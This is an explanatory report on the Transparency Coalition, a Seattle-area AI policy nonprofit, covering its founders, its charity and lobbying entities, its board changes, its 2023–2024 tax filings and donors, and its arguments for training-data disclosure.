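# The Transparency Coalition: its founding, its founders Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, and how it is organized

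## The two founders and why they started the organization

The Transparency Coalition (TCAI) is a small nonprofit in the Seattle area that presses US states to pass laws on artificial intelligence. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, two technology executives, founded it in autumn 2023. At first, they demanded only that developers disclose their training data, the text, images, sound and other material from which an AI model learns. The coalition has since expanded its work to chatbots and child safety, and by 2026 Jaisimha was introducing it to Maryland legislators as a group that protects children.

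The organization consists of two legal entities because of US tax law. A charity, or 501(c)(3), can offer its donors a tax deduction but may lobby only within limits. A social welfare organization, or 501(c)(4), may lobby for its cause without those limits, but its donors get no deduction. According to the 2025 copy of Transparency Coalition's *About us*, the charity handles research and public education, while a 501(c)(4), the Transparency Coalition Action Fund, does the lobbying. Most sizeable nonprofits of either kind must file a Form 990 with the IRS every year, reporting their income, spending and officers' pay. Anyone may read it, though the public version generally leaves out donors' names.

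### Two careers

Eleveld comes from Grand Rapids, Michigan. He studied engineering at Dartmouth College, spent five years as a US Navy submarine officer, earned two more degrees at Stanford and sold software to large companies for a couple of years. In 2000 he co-founded a software company, Vykor. He recalled running the company he had co-founded for seven years and then closing it in *Ensuring Data Transparency for Gen AI models*, a June 2024 interview on the podcast From Startup to Exit. He later closed another company after a failed turnaround, and each time he had to lay off about twenty people at once. He also ran Shiftboard and then Optify, a marketing software startup. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported his next move, to Whitepages, a month after Optify shut down.

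Whitepages, which sold contact and identity information, hired Eleveld in 2013 to lead sales for the arm that checked identities for businesses. He became chief executive of the whole company in 2016, as GeekWire reported at the time. In 2019 the company split in two, and Eleveld took the identity-checking half, renamed Ekata, which by GeekWire's count had 135 employees and served customers such as Airbnb and Stripe. Mastercard (2021) announced in April 2021 that it would buy Ekata for $850 million, and it completed the purchase that June. Eleveld stayed until the summer of 2023.

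Jaisimha, the researcher of the pair, studied in Roorkee, India, and at Tulane University before earning a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of Washington in 1996, with work on AI, computer vision and information retrieval. According to the university's biography, UW ECE's *Jai Jaisimha*, he worked on the digital distribution of music and video at RealNetworks, Microsoft and AOL. He was also an executive at Medio Systems, a mobile search company that Nokia bought in 2014, and he founded Appnique, an advertising technology firm. As chief technology officer of Hitch Works, which ServiceNow bought in 2022, he helped build software that matched employees' skills to jobs. He left a product job at Amazon in March 2023 and became an affiliate professor at the University of Washington that September. The biographies date few of the earlier jobs, so their exact order is uncertain.

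Much of this account comes from the founders themselves. Their Tech Policy Press contributor pages, *Rob Eleveld* and *Jai Jaisimha*, repeat whole sentences from the coalition's website, so they don't independently confirm it. Eleveld's record from 2013 onward is better documented because GeekWire and Mastercard reported it as it happened, long before he was promoting a cause. Those reports also show that he was slightly inaccurate when he told the podcast that he had run Ekata independently for eight years, since that count has to start in 2013, when Ekata was still a unit of Whitepages.

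Jaisimha's biographies have described the company Appnique differently as his purpose has changed. The university says it helps marketers spend money on the people most likely to buy, while an older biography, also titled *Jai Jaisimha*, says it reached consumers on mobile devices more efficiently. The coalition's site says it developed "privacy preserving" advertising technology. These descriptions may all be true, but the newest is the one that suits a privacy campaigner. Eleveld came from the personal information business, at Whitepages, which people used for background checks, reverse phone searches and tenant screening. His later argument depends heavily on his experience of paying for data.

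### From a campfire to the state legislatures

Eleveld says he was already worried about AI in June 2023. He and Jaisimha had known each other socially for 15 years or more, and their families often joined the same annual camping trip. That year's trip was on Whidbey Island, north of Seattle, according to GeekWire, and the two men talked about AI around the campfire. A week later Jaisimha emailed to suggest that they meet and talk more. The only accounts on record are the founders' own, but they are plausible, and interviews like these are decent evidence of what people think motivated them.

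The founders describe somewhat different motives, Jaisimha's more technical and Eleveld's more parental. Jaisimha told GeekWire he had grown concerned about "the sloppy nature of data collection practices" and inflated promises about what the algorithms could do. Eleveld's three children, then aged 18 to 22, had grown up with social media, and he considered the decision to leave social media companies alone a failed experiment. He had also worked in payments, which is heavily regulated because some people commit fraud, and he saw no reason for technology companies to face so much less regulation. *National coalition supports regulating AI to protect the public*, podcaster Frank Knapp's summary of a later interview he conducted, focuses on the children's generation and leaves out training data.

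Eleveld had first looked for an existing board to join. He told From Startup to Exit that parents, copyright holders, labor groups and researchers all wanted AI policy, but state legislators had no time to develop it. He estimated that in about 40 of the 50 state legislatures, each member has a single staffer who does little more than scheduling. He saw a need for someone between the two sides to explain the technology to legislators in person and draft language they could put into bills. Eleveld and his wife provided the seed money. The founders set up a 501(c)(4) first because the work involved lobbying. Jaisimha found that meetings were easier to get because they had nothing to sell.

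The same reasoning led the founders to focus on states rather than Congress. Eleveld argued that states move faster and copy one another. His main example was California's consumer privacy law. By his count, 17 states had by then passed some kind of privacy act, many of them drawing on California's. Shirish Nadkarni, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that startups find it painful to track different rules in every state. Eleveld answered that the pain is useful because once eight or ten states have laws, the industry itself starts asking for a national standard. That is a plausible account of how federal law gets made, but it means that small companies, which the coalition says it wants to support, have to deal with some of that difficulty in the meantime. The founders started with Washington and California and planned to reach eight or nine states in 2025.

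The sources give different dates for the founding. *A call for AI data transparency* (Gillam, 2024), a University of Washington profile of Jaisimha, dates it to October 2023, and Eleveld told the podcast that they "stood this up" in October. The Action Fund's first Form 990, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Transparency Coalition Action Fund*, covers a period that begins on September 14, 2023, and its description of the group's work puts the founding in September. Jaisimha signed that return, so both dates come from the founders. Most likely, the two men created the legal entity on September 14 and began work in earnest in October.

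### The argument about training data

Jaisimha argued in 2024 that most efforts to regulate AI dealt with what the systems produce, while many of the harms began with the material that went into them. He said developers were taking in enormous amounts of material that nobody had checked, and he blamed this for false answers, the exposure of personal information and the use of copyrighted work without permission.

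Eleveld compared the remedy to the nutrition label on a cereal box. A developer would disclose its broad sources, whether they included personal or copyrighted material, and whether it held a license. The founders also wanted audits and a requirement that developers get consent before using personal or copyrighted material. Developers would then have to pay for data, which Eleveld told GeekWire would become "part of your cost of goods." That cost would lead them to build smaller models for specific purposes, such as detecting pancreatic cancer. A smaller dataset would also make faults easier to trace. Eleveld said Ekata's fraud scores went wrong in Southeast Asia and Europe because the company had less data there, so it went to customers in those regions for more.

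Gillam's profile states as fact that a model with a transparent, curated dataset is less prone to "hallucinations," or plausible falsehoods. Research supports this only in part. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that curation significantly reduces such errors. But it also recommends wide and diverse coverage, because models hallucinate where their data are thin. Shrinking a dataset to keep it clean may therefore create gaps that lead to more false answers, unless the questions put to the model are just as narrow.

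In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a model can be expected to produce errors even if its training data contain none. They began with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, and showed that any language model can be used for this by counting as valid the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. The rate at which the model generates errors is then, roughly, at least twice the rate at which it missorts statements. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so nothing else in the data helps with sorting statements about them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

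A model could escape the result by answering "I don't know" to everything, but the usual tests discourage it from saying so even occasionally. They give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune models to score well are teaching them to guess. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, a company the founders criticize by name, but the proof does not depend on the authors' good faith. The authors acknowledge that flawed data would raise error rates further. They also cite experiments in which further training on new information first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) likewise traces the problem to several stages, including when the model is answering.

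So cleaner data should help, but it will not cure the problem. Jaisimha allowed for this when he told the podcast that training data lay behind many of the harms, though not all. But Eleveld, speaking of a chatbot that had told a user to commit suicide, blamed a loss of control over training data, "pure and simple," which is a stronger claim than the research supports.

The founders' arguments are stronger on privacy and copyright, where the harm is the taking itself and doesn't depend on how models make errors. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* describes US law on training without permission as ambiguous, but Eleveld spoke as though 150 years of licensing practice had settled the legal question.

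### Whether disclosure leads to licensing

California's AB 2013, the 2024 law for which Eleveld testified in Sacramento, according to the Transparency Coalition, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. They must state whether the data include copyrighted or personal material and whether they bought or licensed the data, but the law does not require them to license anything. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that disclosure policies often require developers to publish less than the stated goals would need, that few mechanisms exist to check what developers publish, and that publication may not change anyone's conduct. Checking is also technically hard, because outsiders who can only query a finished model have little means of telling what data went into it.

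Disclosure probably influences developers by exposing them to lawsuits. Eleveld hinted at this when he said that a developer who had to publish its sources would think hard about leaving personal information in. A copyright owner who learns from a summary that a developer used a certain collection of books has grounds to sue or to bargain. But the threat of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to publish less, and *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* reports that they commonly cite it when they do.

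Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The researchers found only five summaries, four of which met the legal standard. Those four included summaries from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project, so small teams could evidently comply. The European Commission could not enforce the rule until later in 2026, so these findings may reveal little about how the largest developers would behave if they faced penalties.

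Access to the data itself can achieve more than a summary. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* notes that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset, and that the public knows this only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. A developer's short summary would be unlikely to have revealed it. The founders have always asked for more than a label. Besides audits and consent, the coalition has called, in *TCAI urges adoption of ‘Do Not Train’ data and Training Data Request*, for a marker that owners could use to forbid the use of their work. The consent requirement is the part of the program that would create a cost, and AB 2013 does not include it.

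### Narrow models and general ones

Even if developers had to pay for data, it is not obvious that they would build smaller models. Eleveld's evidence was Ekata, which spent $11 million on data licenses in the year it was sold, out of revenue of about $67 million. That was several times what it spent on cloud computing. But Ekata was a narrow business because it sold fraud detection, not because data was expensive. A rich developer might pay the fee and keep building large models, since it could spread the expense over many more customers than a small rival has. Eleveld himself pointed out that the big companies had already announced licensing deals, including one with Reddit.

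Gowri Shankar, the podcast's other host, challenged the founders by suggesting that if researchers working with a large language model managed to cure cancer, it would be "worth the trouble." Jaisimha replied that a single model doesn't need to both summarize Shakespeare and analyze proteins. He pointed to startups from the Institute for Protein Design that generate synthetic training data because nobody can find that kind of protein chemistry by crawling the web. He also cited companies that had used predictive AI in drug discovery since the late 1990s.

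This is a good answer for problems that somebody has already identified and can collect data for. It is a weaker answer to the main appeal of a general model, whose builders don't have to know in advance what people will ask of it. Specialized models are also awkward to use for problems that draw on several fields at once. The coalition has nevertheless continued to contrast the two kinds of model. *Chatbot Companions*, a slide presentation supporting a 2026 Oregon bill, compares a small model trained on images of healthy and cancerous pancreases with a "foundational" one trained on copyrighted work, personal information and content from the dark web, and credits the small one with precise detection.

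Jaisimha had conceded more in his interview with Gillam. He said that developers who want to solve real problems could either build for a specific purpose from the start or refine one of the big generative models. A refined model would still depend on the enormous dataset that he and Eleveld objected to.

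## Two legal entities, their boards and the people who do the work

The founders created the Action Fund more than six months before the charity. The charity's first tax period began on April 3, 2024, according to its first return on Siviq, the website where Civic Intelligence republishes nonprofits' tax filings. GeekWire profiled the group that April and described it as only a 501(c)(4), which had been accurate until that month. The Action Fund ticked the name-change box on its 2023 and 2024 returns, so it probably started under another name, which does not appear in the returns.

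### What each entity does

Their work in 2024 followed the legal division fairly closely. The charity posted teaching modules on subjects such as training data and privacy, and published its first research report, *Privacy Harms in the AI Age*. It reported no lobbying. The Action Fund reported in its 2024 return, also on Siviq, that it worked with Washington state legislators on the wording of a bill and had meetings in California about several others, including AB 2013.

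An advocacy group could do all of this through a 501(c)(4), and for its first months this one did. But raising money would be harder because donors couldn't deduct their gifts. On its donation page, *Support us*, the Transparency Coalition asks for tax-deductible gifts and gives the charity's legal name. Private foundations also find charities simpler to fund, because they must supervise how most other kinds of groups spend their grants.

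Running everything through a charity would restrict the lobbying instead. A charity that chooses to have the tax authority judge its lobbying by how much it spends may devote 20 percent of its first $500,000 in annual spending to lobbying, and a smaller share of anything above that. Lobbying here means taking a view on specific legislation. A charity can therefore explain to a legislator how developers collect training data without using any of its allowance, but asking the legislator to vote for AB 2013 would use some of it.

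It is often hard to tell which entity is acting. CalMatters' *The Transparency Coalition.AI (TCAI)*, a page in the California news organization's legislative testimony database, groups appearances up to July 2026 under one name, and none of the three variants linked to it identifies the Action Fund. A press release about the Transparency Coalition's report on 2025 state AI laws describes the publisher as a 501(c)(3). In October 2026, the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* said that team members had commented on bill language in Illinois and testified in California, without distinguishing the two entities. Sharing a name is not improper, but an outsider cannot tell from the name alone who paid for a particular piece of lobbying.

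### How the two are tied

In 2024 the two entities operated almost as one. They shared a suite in Bellevue, a phone number and a website. One firm prepared both tax returns, and an accountant compiled or reviewed their financial statements on a consolidated basis, treating the two as one group.

The founders reported on both returns that the entities had reimbursed each other's expenses. Linked nonprofits do this partly to keep a charity from subsidizing its partner's lobbying. If the charity pays a bill that is partly the Action Fund's, the Action Fund pays back its share. The founders answered no to a question about sharing facilities, equipment or other assets, which is hard to reconcile with the entities using the same suite and website.

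Each founder led one entity. Eleveld, the charity's president and treasurer, worked 30 hours a week there and 10 at the Action Fund, while Jaisimha, who chaired the Action Fund and was the charity's secretary, did the reverse. These figures are probably rough. The Action Fund's 2023 return lists each man at one hour a week, even though they were launching a website and making their first contacts in two legislatures during those months.

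In this part of the return, each organization reports who controls the other. The charity reports that it directly controls the Action Fund, and the Action Fund reports that no entity controls the charity. The Action Fund's entry therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the charity's claim.

For tax purposes, one nonprofit counts as controlling another if it can appoint most of the other's directors, or if most of the other's directors are also its own directors, officers or employees. In 2024, the Action Fund's two directors also held two of the three seats on the charity's board. They were a majority on both boards, so the overlap does not show which entity was in charge, and in practice the same two men ran both.

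### The boards

The charity's third director in 2024 was Kelly Mortel Prime, who gave it about an hour a week. The charity counted two of its three directors as independent, and the Action Fund counted one of its two. Broadly, a director is independent on a Form 990 if the organization and its affiliates do not pay him and he has no significant business dealings with them, so even a founder or major donor can qualify. Both entities paid Jaisimha, so the Action Fund's one independent director must have been Eleveld, who also ran the charity and had put up seed money with his wife.

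The boards grew in May 2025, when the Transparency Coalition (2025) announced four appointments, three of them to the charity's board:

- Christy Johnson, chief executive of Artemis Connection, had held senior positions at companies including McKinsey and Group Health.
- Yoko Miyashita, chief executive of the online cannabis platform Leafly, had been general counsel of Getty Images, where she led an antitrust campaign against Google on behalf of creators. Of the three, she has the most direct experience of the copyright disputes that concern the founders.
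- Leigh McMillan was chief executive of Whitepages, Eleveld's former company. She joined it in 2017, while he was running it, and took over in 2019, the year he left with Ekata.

The fourth appointee, Casey Mock, joined the two founders on the Action Fund's board. He was advising Jonathan Haidt, the New York University professor who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, a bestseller about smartphones and childhood. Before that he was policy chief at the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design. He had also worked for a Republican governor of Vermont and a Democratic governor of Minnesota, and on state and local tax policy at Amazon. He was the only one of the four whose career had been mainly in public policy, and his recent jobs fit the coalition's turn toward protecting children.

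The appointments changed the charity's board more than the Action Fund's. According to the announcement, the new directors joined only Eleveld, and a late 2025 copy of Transparency Coalition's *Board of directors* lists neither Jaisimha nor Prime. So the founders went from two of the charity's three seats to one of four, but kept two of three at the Action Fund, which does the lobbying. Eleveld became the only person on both boards. Shared directors alone would no longer give either entity control of the other, though the power to appoint directors still could.

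Three outsiders can now outvote Eleveld at the charity, although one of them used to work for him. McMillan may also have a conflict of interest. Her company, Whitepages, sells personal information, and the coalition wants developers to get consent before they use such information to train models. Her knowledge of the trade is useful to the board, but Whitepages could have a stake in how broad a consent rule is.

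The membership of both boards at the end of 2026 is uncertain. The most recent available list of the charity's directors dates from late 2025, and the latest evidence for the Action Fund's board is the May 2025 announcement. The founders' two-part structure appears to have survived, since the coalition's website still had a separate Action Fund section in October 2026.

### Advisers and contractors

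Neither entity reported any employees in 2024. That count comes from wage statements, so it excludes anyone paid as a contractor. The charity reported 15 tax forms for payments to contractors and certain other recipients, and the Action Fund reported 10. Some recipients may be in both counts, and some may have been suppliers such as law firms. Yet the founders also answered that the two entities shared paid employees. They may have meant Jaisimha, whom both paid.

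Transparency Coalition's *TCAI Experts*, also in a copy from late 2025, describes six people, three of them technologists. Adam Cappio and Steve Wimmer are senior technical and policy advisors. Cappio managed products at RealNetworks, Expedia and Nordstrom, and Wimmer worked for product design firms and then in IT leadership at Providence St. Joseph Health. Chris Steck, the senior technical advisor, has spent more than 25 years on technology strategy and standards. Most recently he led work on content authenticity at EIDR, a registry that assigns identifying codes to films and television programs. His work there is closely related to the coalition's proposed "Do Not Train" marker.

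The other three handle communications and fundraising. Bruce Barcott, the editorial lead, is an author and magazine journalist who explains AI to readers without technical training. Laura Morarity, the senior marketing advisor, oversees the coalition's brand, online presence and content strategy. Valerie Courtney, the development advisor, is a fundraiser who worked on a record-breaking campaign for the hospital Seattle Children's. None of the six has the title of lobbyist, but Eleveld and Jaisimha have met legislators themselves, and the Action Fund paid for government and public affairs work in 2023.

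The 2024 returns identify only one of the six, Courtney, as a paid contractor. Her consulting firm planned and ran a fundraising campaign for the charity. Two firms in Grand Rapids, Michigan, Eleveld's home town, did grant research and writing. These names are public because a charity must identify the professional fundraisers it pays above a fairly low threshold. The threshold for other contractors is $100,000, and neither entity paid anyone that much.

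The coalition could therefore have paid Barcott, Wimmer and the rest without naming them, and it probably did if they were already working for it in 2024. The charity counted two volunteers that year and the Action Fund one. Those numbers match the unpaid directors on each board, so they don't include any unpaid advisers.

The founders seem to have recruited partly from their own professional circles. Jaisimha, Cappio and Steck all worked at RealNetworks, Eleveld and Cappio both studied engineering at Dartmouth, and McMillan came from Whitepages. It is not clear from the biographies that all these people knew one another beforehand. If they did, those ties would have helped the new group find experienced people quickly, though old colleagues may be slower to challenge a founder.

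Less is known about the staff in 2026. Barcott was still writing for the website in late October, when he credited an unnamed "team of policy and technical experts" with advising lawmakers on audits of AI developers. Jaisimha was still representing the coalition before legislators that year. It is unclear whether the other five advisers remain or whether either entity has since hired employees.

### Governance policies

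The Action Fund had no conflict-of-interest policy in 2023, but both entities had one in 2024. The policy requires a director with an interest in a transaction to disclose the facts to the board. The other directors then decide whether a conflict exists and vote on whether the transaction is fair and in the organization's interest. Directors also periodically sign a statement agreeing to comply.

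The procedure is sensible but offers little protection on a board of two. If the Action Fund's directors had applied it to Jaisimha's pay in 2024, only Eleveld could have voted. Neither entity reported that year that independent people had set its officers' pay using figures from comparable organizations. Mock's arrival in 2025 gave the Action Fund a second voter in such cases. At the charity, three directors can now judge a transaction that involves Eleveld.

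Neither entity had a whistleblower policy, a document-retention policy or an independent audit in 2024. An accountant compiled or reviewed their financial statements, which is a weaker check than an audit. The form has a single box for both services, so it does not show which one the accountant performed. In a compilation, an accountant arranges the client's figures without testing them. In a review, the accountant also asks questions and looks for anomalies, but does not gather the evidence an auditor would.

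Federal tax law does not require these policies, and the gaps mean little in a group this small. A whistleblower policy mainly protects staff who report wrongdoing, and these entities reported no employees. An audit would have taken money from a small budget. The favorable answers also call for caution, because the founders supplied them and a "yes" shows only that a policy exists, not whether the directors have ever had to use it.

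The dates on the returns are firmer evidence of how the founders handled administration. Jaisimha signed the Action Fund's 2023 return on April 23, 2025. It was due in May 2024, or in November with the longest extension, so it seems to have been filed at least five months late. Both 2024 returns followed within two weeks and were on time. The delay was probably a beginner's mistake, but it left the public without a return from a group that was asking AI developers to disclose more.

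## Where the money comes from and how it is spent

In April 2024, Eleveld told GeekWire that he and his wife were providing the coalition's initial seed funding. In its first tax period, the last three and a half months of 2023, the Action Fund took in $250,000 in contributions, and its only other income was $168 in interest. The contributions are consistent with Eleveld's account, since the charity did not yet exist and the founders told GeekWire they were now looking for grants from foundations and family offices.

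The Action Fund's 2023 Form 990, as republished by Civic Intelligence, cannot confirm the account because the public copy redacts the names of large donors and the amounts they gave. The Elevelds could have given all $250,000, or several people could have contributed. The IRS may not know either, because 501(c)(4) organizations have not had to report their donors' names since 2020, though they must keep a record of them.

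### Income and reserves

The latest available returns are for 2024. Both entities had until November 2026 at the latest to file for 2025, and the IRS often takes months to release a return, so newer figures may appear soon.

| Entity and period | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Fund, September 14 to December 31, 2023 | $250,168 | $120,820 | $129,348 |
| Action Fund, 2024 | $200,311 | $259,902 | $69,757 |
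| Charity, April 3 to December 31, 2024 | $459,222 | $268,310 | $190,912 |

Adding the two 2024 rows together would count some money twice. The Action Fund reported paying $24,000 to an affiliate, and the charity reported receiving $24,000 in reimbursed expenses, so this was almost certainly one payment between them. Excluding that payment, the coalition took in about $635,500 in 2024 and spent about $504,200. All but $533 of the income came from contributions, none of them government grants.

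The two entities ended 2024 with about $260,700 between them, enough for roughly six months at that year's rate of spending. Most of it belonged to the charity. The Action Fund had spent almost $60,000 more than it raised and had only enough left for about three months. The charity could not freely cover the shortfall, because the limits on its own lobbying also apply to money it gives another group for lobbying. Donors may have preferred the charity for the tax deduction, which would have made teaching modules easier to fund than meetings about bills.

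### An inference about the charity's donors

One figure in the charity's 2024 return, on Siviq, gives a clue to its donors. To avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, a charity of this type normally has to show that at least a third of its support comes from the public. It calculates that share on a form called Schedule A, leaving out any part of a donor's giving above 2 percent of its total support. A husband and wife count as one donor. Gifts from government bodies and other publicly supported charities count in full.

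The charity's total support was $459,222, which put the 2 percent limit at $9,184. It reported an excess of $816 over that limit. A single gift of $10,000 would produce exactly that excess. Two or three gifts just over the limit could also produce it, but they could not all be round amounts, so one gift is more likely.

If the other $425,000 came entirely from donors who stayed within the limit, there were at least 47 of them, which is a lot for a new group in nine months. Otherwise, much of it must have come through publicly supported charities, including the sponsors of donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives money to the sponsor, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends where the money should go, but the sponsor legally makes the gift. Most of the money probably came through such charities, because total contributions were exactly $435,000, and dozens of small gifts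 would rarely add up to such a round number.

All of this is inference, and it assumes the accountant filled in the schedule correctly. A mistake would have had no immediate consequence, because a charity in its first five years qualifies as publicly supported without passing the test. If the schedule is right, the Elevelds gave the charity no more than $10,000 directly in 2024. They could have given it more through a donor-advised fund, or given money to the Action Fund, which does not have to file this schedule.

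### The one named funder

Apart from the Elevelds, the only funder identified so far is the Hug Morenz Foundation for Media Literacy, a small private foundation in Covington, Washington. Grantable's *Transparency Coalition Ai*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists a single grant to the charity, $32,500 from the foundation in 2025, with the stated purpose of furthering media literacy. The foundation made three grants that year totaling about $120,000, according to Grantable's *Hug Morenz Foundation for Media Literacy*. Grantable is a secondhand source, so the grant is less certain than the figures in the coalition's own returns.

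Intellispect's *Hug Morenz Foundation For Media Literacy* indicates that the foundation's accounting year ends in August, so "2025" probably means September 2024 to August 2025. A private foundation's gift is subject to the 2 percent limit, and $32,500 received in 2024 would have exceeded it by more than $23,000. The charity reported an excess of $816 on its Schedule A, so it probably received the grant between January and August 2025.

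Grantable describes the foundation as the charity's largest recorded funder, but the grant equals only about a twentieth of what the two entities raised in 2024. Grantable finds grants in the tax returns of the organizations that made them, so it misses gifts from individuals. It should eventually include any large grants from donor-advised funds, because the funds' sponsors have to list the groups they support. It shows none so far, which is slight evidence against the inference above, though Grantable warns that filings appear after a delay. Even a complete listing would name only the sponsor, not the person who recommended the gift.

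### What the money paid for

Three kinds of expense, each close to $120,000, made up about 70 percent of the coalition's spending in 2024. The table leaves out the $24,000 that the Action Fund paid to the charity.

| Expense in 2024 | Action Fund | Charity | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, consultants and similar services | $103,743 | $17,100 | $120,843 |
| Jaisimha's pay | $40,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
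| Public relations and communications | $48,048 | $68,490 | $116,538 |
| Professional fundraisers | $0 | $60,564 | $60,564 |
| Information technology | $10,951 | $19,486 | $30,437 |
| Legal and accounting fees | $9,051 | $19,353 | $28,404 |
| Travel | $14,333 | $400 | $14,733 |
| Office costs and insurance | $9,776 | $2,917 | $12,693 |

Jaisimha was the only officer either entity paid. He received $30,000 for the last months of 2023, a rate of about $100,000 a year, and $120,000 for 2024. Each 2024 return lists the full $120,000 because the form also covers pay from related organizations, so adding the two returns double-counts his pay. Siviq calculates top officer pay as 60 percent of the Action Fund's revenue and 26 percent of the charity's, but it counts the full $120,000 against each entity. His pay was 19 percent of their combined revenue.

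Siviq also ranks Jaisimha's 2024 pay above that of at least 98 percent of similar nonprofits. Even his $30,000 in 2023 put the Action Fund in the 95th percentile, so most groups in the comparison evidently pay their officers little or nothing. His $120,000, for what the returns describe as a 40-hour week, is probably well below what a technology executive in Seattle could earn.

Eleveld reported the same total hours but no pay. The charity paid Jaisimha twice as much as the Action Fund did, for a third of the hours. The hours are approximate, and the $24,000 that the Action Fund paid the charity may have covered some of his time, so the difference is not evidence of anything improper.

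The Action Fund spent $75,400 on contractors and $28,343 on program consultants, but its 2024 return does not list their duties. In 2023, its largest expense was website development, at $46,581, and it spent $24,000 on government and public affairs. The 2024 return has no line for government and public affairs and no total for lobbying, so it is impossible to tell from it how much of the contractors' work was lobbying. The Action Fund spent 36 times as much on travel as the charity, which fits the division of labor between them, since the Action Fund's work involved meeting legislators.

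The charity paid its three fundraising firms $60,563, with $41,000 going to Valerie Courtney's firm, $12,031 to the grant writers and $7,532 to the firm that researched possible funders. The charity reported that their work brought in nothing that year, which suggests that the $435,000 came through the founders' own contacts. The firms' work may still have led to donations later, since foundations can take months to decide on an application and the firms may have been preparing for 2025. Including minor office costs, the charity spent 14 cents on fundraising for every dollar donors gave.

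The founders classed 94 percent of the Action Fund's spending and 69 percent of the charity's as program work. These shares are somewhat high because they include all of Jaisimha's pay and all spending on public relations. Jaisimha was an officer of both entities and must have spent some time on administration, and public relations can attract donors as well as inform the public.

### Whether the coalition should name its donors

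In a 2025 copy of its *Support us* page, the Transparency Coalition tells prospective donors that gifts "do not influence our policy positions or editorial coverage." It describes its donors only as people from a range of political, philosophical and business backgrounds. No full list of them has come to light, so outsiders cannot test this assurance. The coalition also says on the page that it "is run independently of our donors." If Eleveld's account of the seed funding is right, that cannot be strictly true, because he was a donor who also helped found the coalition and was running the charity. His influence is no secret, though, and is to be expected of a founder who paid the first bills. It is harder to tell whether any other large donor has a stake in the laws the coalition supports.

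Some businesses would benefit if states required developers to get consent for training data. Companies that own large collections of text or images could sell more licenses, and a developer that had already paid for its data would gain on rivals that had not. There is no evidence that any such company has funded the coalition, but outsiders cannot rule it out without a list of donors.

Another AI group has already faced this objection. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calls it ironic that Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that wants AI companies to be more open, passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs while keeping its own donors anonymous. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The comparison is only partly fair to the Transparency Coalition, which spent about a tenth as much in 2024 and reported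 no campaign activity. But legislators who hear testimony on a bill have much the same reason as voters to ask who funds the groups trying to persuade them.

Donors also have reasons to want privacy. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP to hand over its membership list, because members whose names had come out before had lost jobs and faced threats. In 2021 the court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. A donor to the coalition is unlikely to face the kind of treatment NAACP members did, but one who works for a large technology company, or sells to one, might reasonably fear losing a job or a contract.

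Opponents can also use a donor's name to avoid discussing a bill on its merits. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* attacked two nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, over their financial and staffing ties. It said Encode AI's founder had named the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire, as the group's main source of money. Two of the states in that article, Utah and Tennessee, were among the coalition's priorities for 2024 and 2025, so the coalition could lose Republican support there if it published a list of its donors. But a Republican legislator might consider the same information relevant, and would probably trust the coalition less after learning it from a newspaper.

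Other campaigners for openness do publish their funders. Transparency International EU's *Who supports us* lists the funders and amounts behind the group's 2026 budget of around €1 million, including €304,481 from the Adessium Foundation. But institutions are easier to name than individuals, and if the inference about donor-advised funds is right, much of the coalition's money may come from individuals who chose to give privately.

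The coalition asks AI developers to disclose the broad sources of their training data, but not to name every person whose work they used. It could disclose its own funding in similar detail by stating how much came from the founders, foundations and other individuals, and whether any came from AI developers or companies that license data. That would answer the main question about conflicts of interest without exposing small donors. The case for naming large donors is stronger at the Action Fund, because their money pays for lobbying.

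Planned changes to the tax forms are unlikely to reveal the coalition's private donors. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative to Expose Hidden Funding*, from April 2026, sets out plans for charities to report more about government grants, government contracts and fiscal sponsorship, in which one nonprofit handles money for another project. The plans do not extend to the names of private donors, and the coalition reported no government grants in 2024.

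## How its mission and legislative work have grown

The mission stated on the coalition's website is to champion policies that make AI serve "safety, transparency, and the public good." The Action Fund's 2024 tax return, on Siviq, gives the same mission. The mission doesn't mention training data, so the founders could take up chatbots and deepfakes without rewriting it.

The 2025 copy of the Transparency Coalition's *About us* page lists five guiding principles. The first is to protect citizens, starting with children, whose well-being the coalition says companies have treated as an afterthought for 20 years. The second, "Do Something," calls for rules with active enforcement and echoes Eleveld's complaint about social media. The coalition also promises to work with partners, to support small businesses and copyright holders, and to "Play The Long Game" against larger opponents. People's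 control over who uses their data, the founders' main cause in 2024, appears only under the fourth principle.

In *AI Safeguards*, the Transparency Coalition describes itself as "neither dismissing nor endorsing the catastrophic fears" that some people have raised about AI. It aims for practical solutions to known safety and privacy risks, not a ban on AI. This position is convenient for a lobbying group because a legislator can vote to label AI-made images without holding any view on whether AI will escape human control. But a program built around known harms offers little guidance on harms that haven't happened yet.

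### From training data to chatbots

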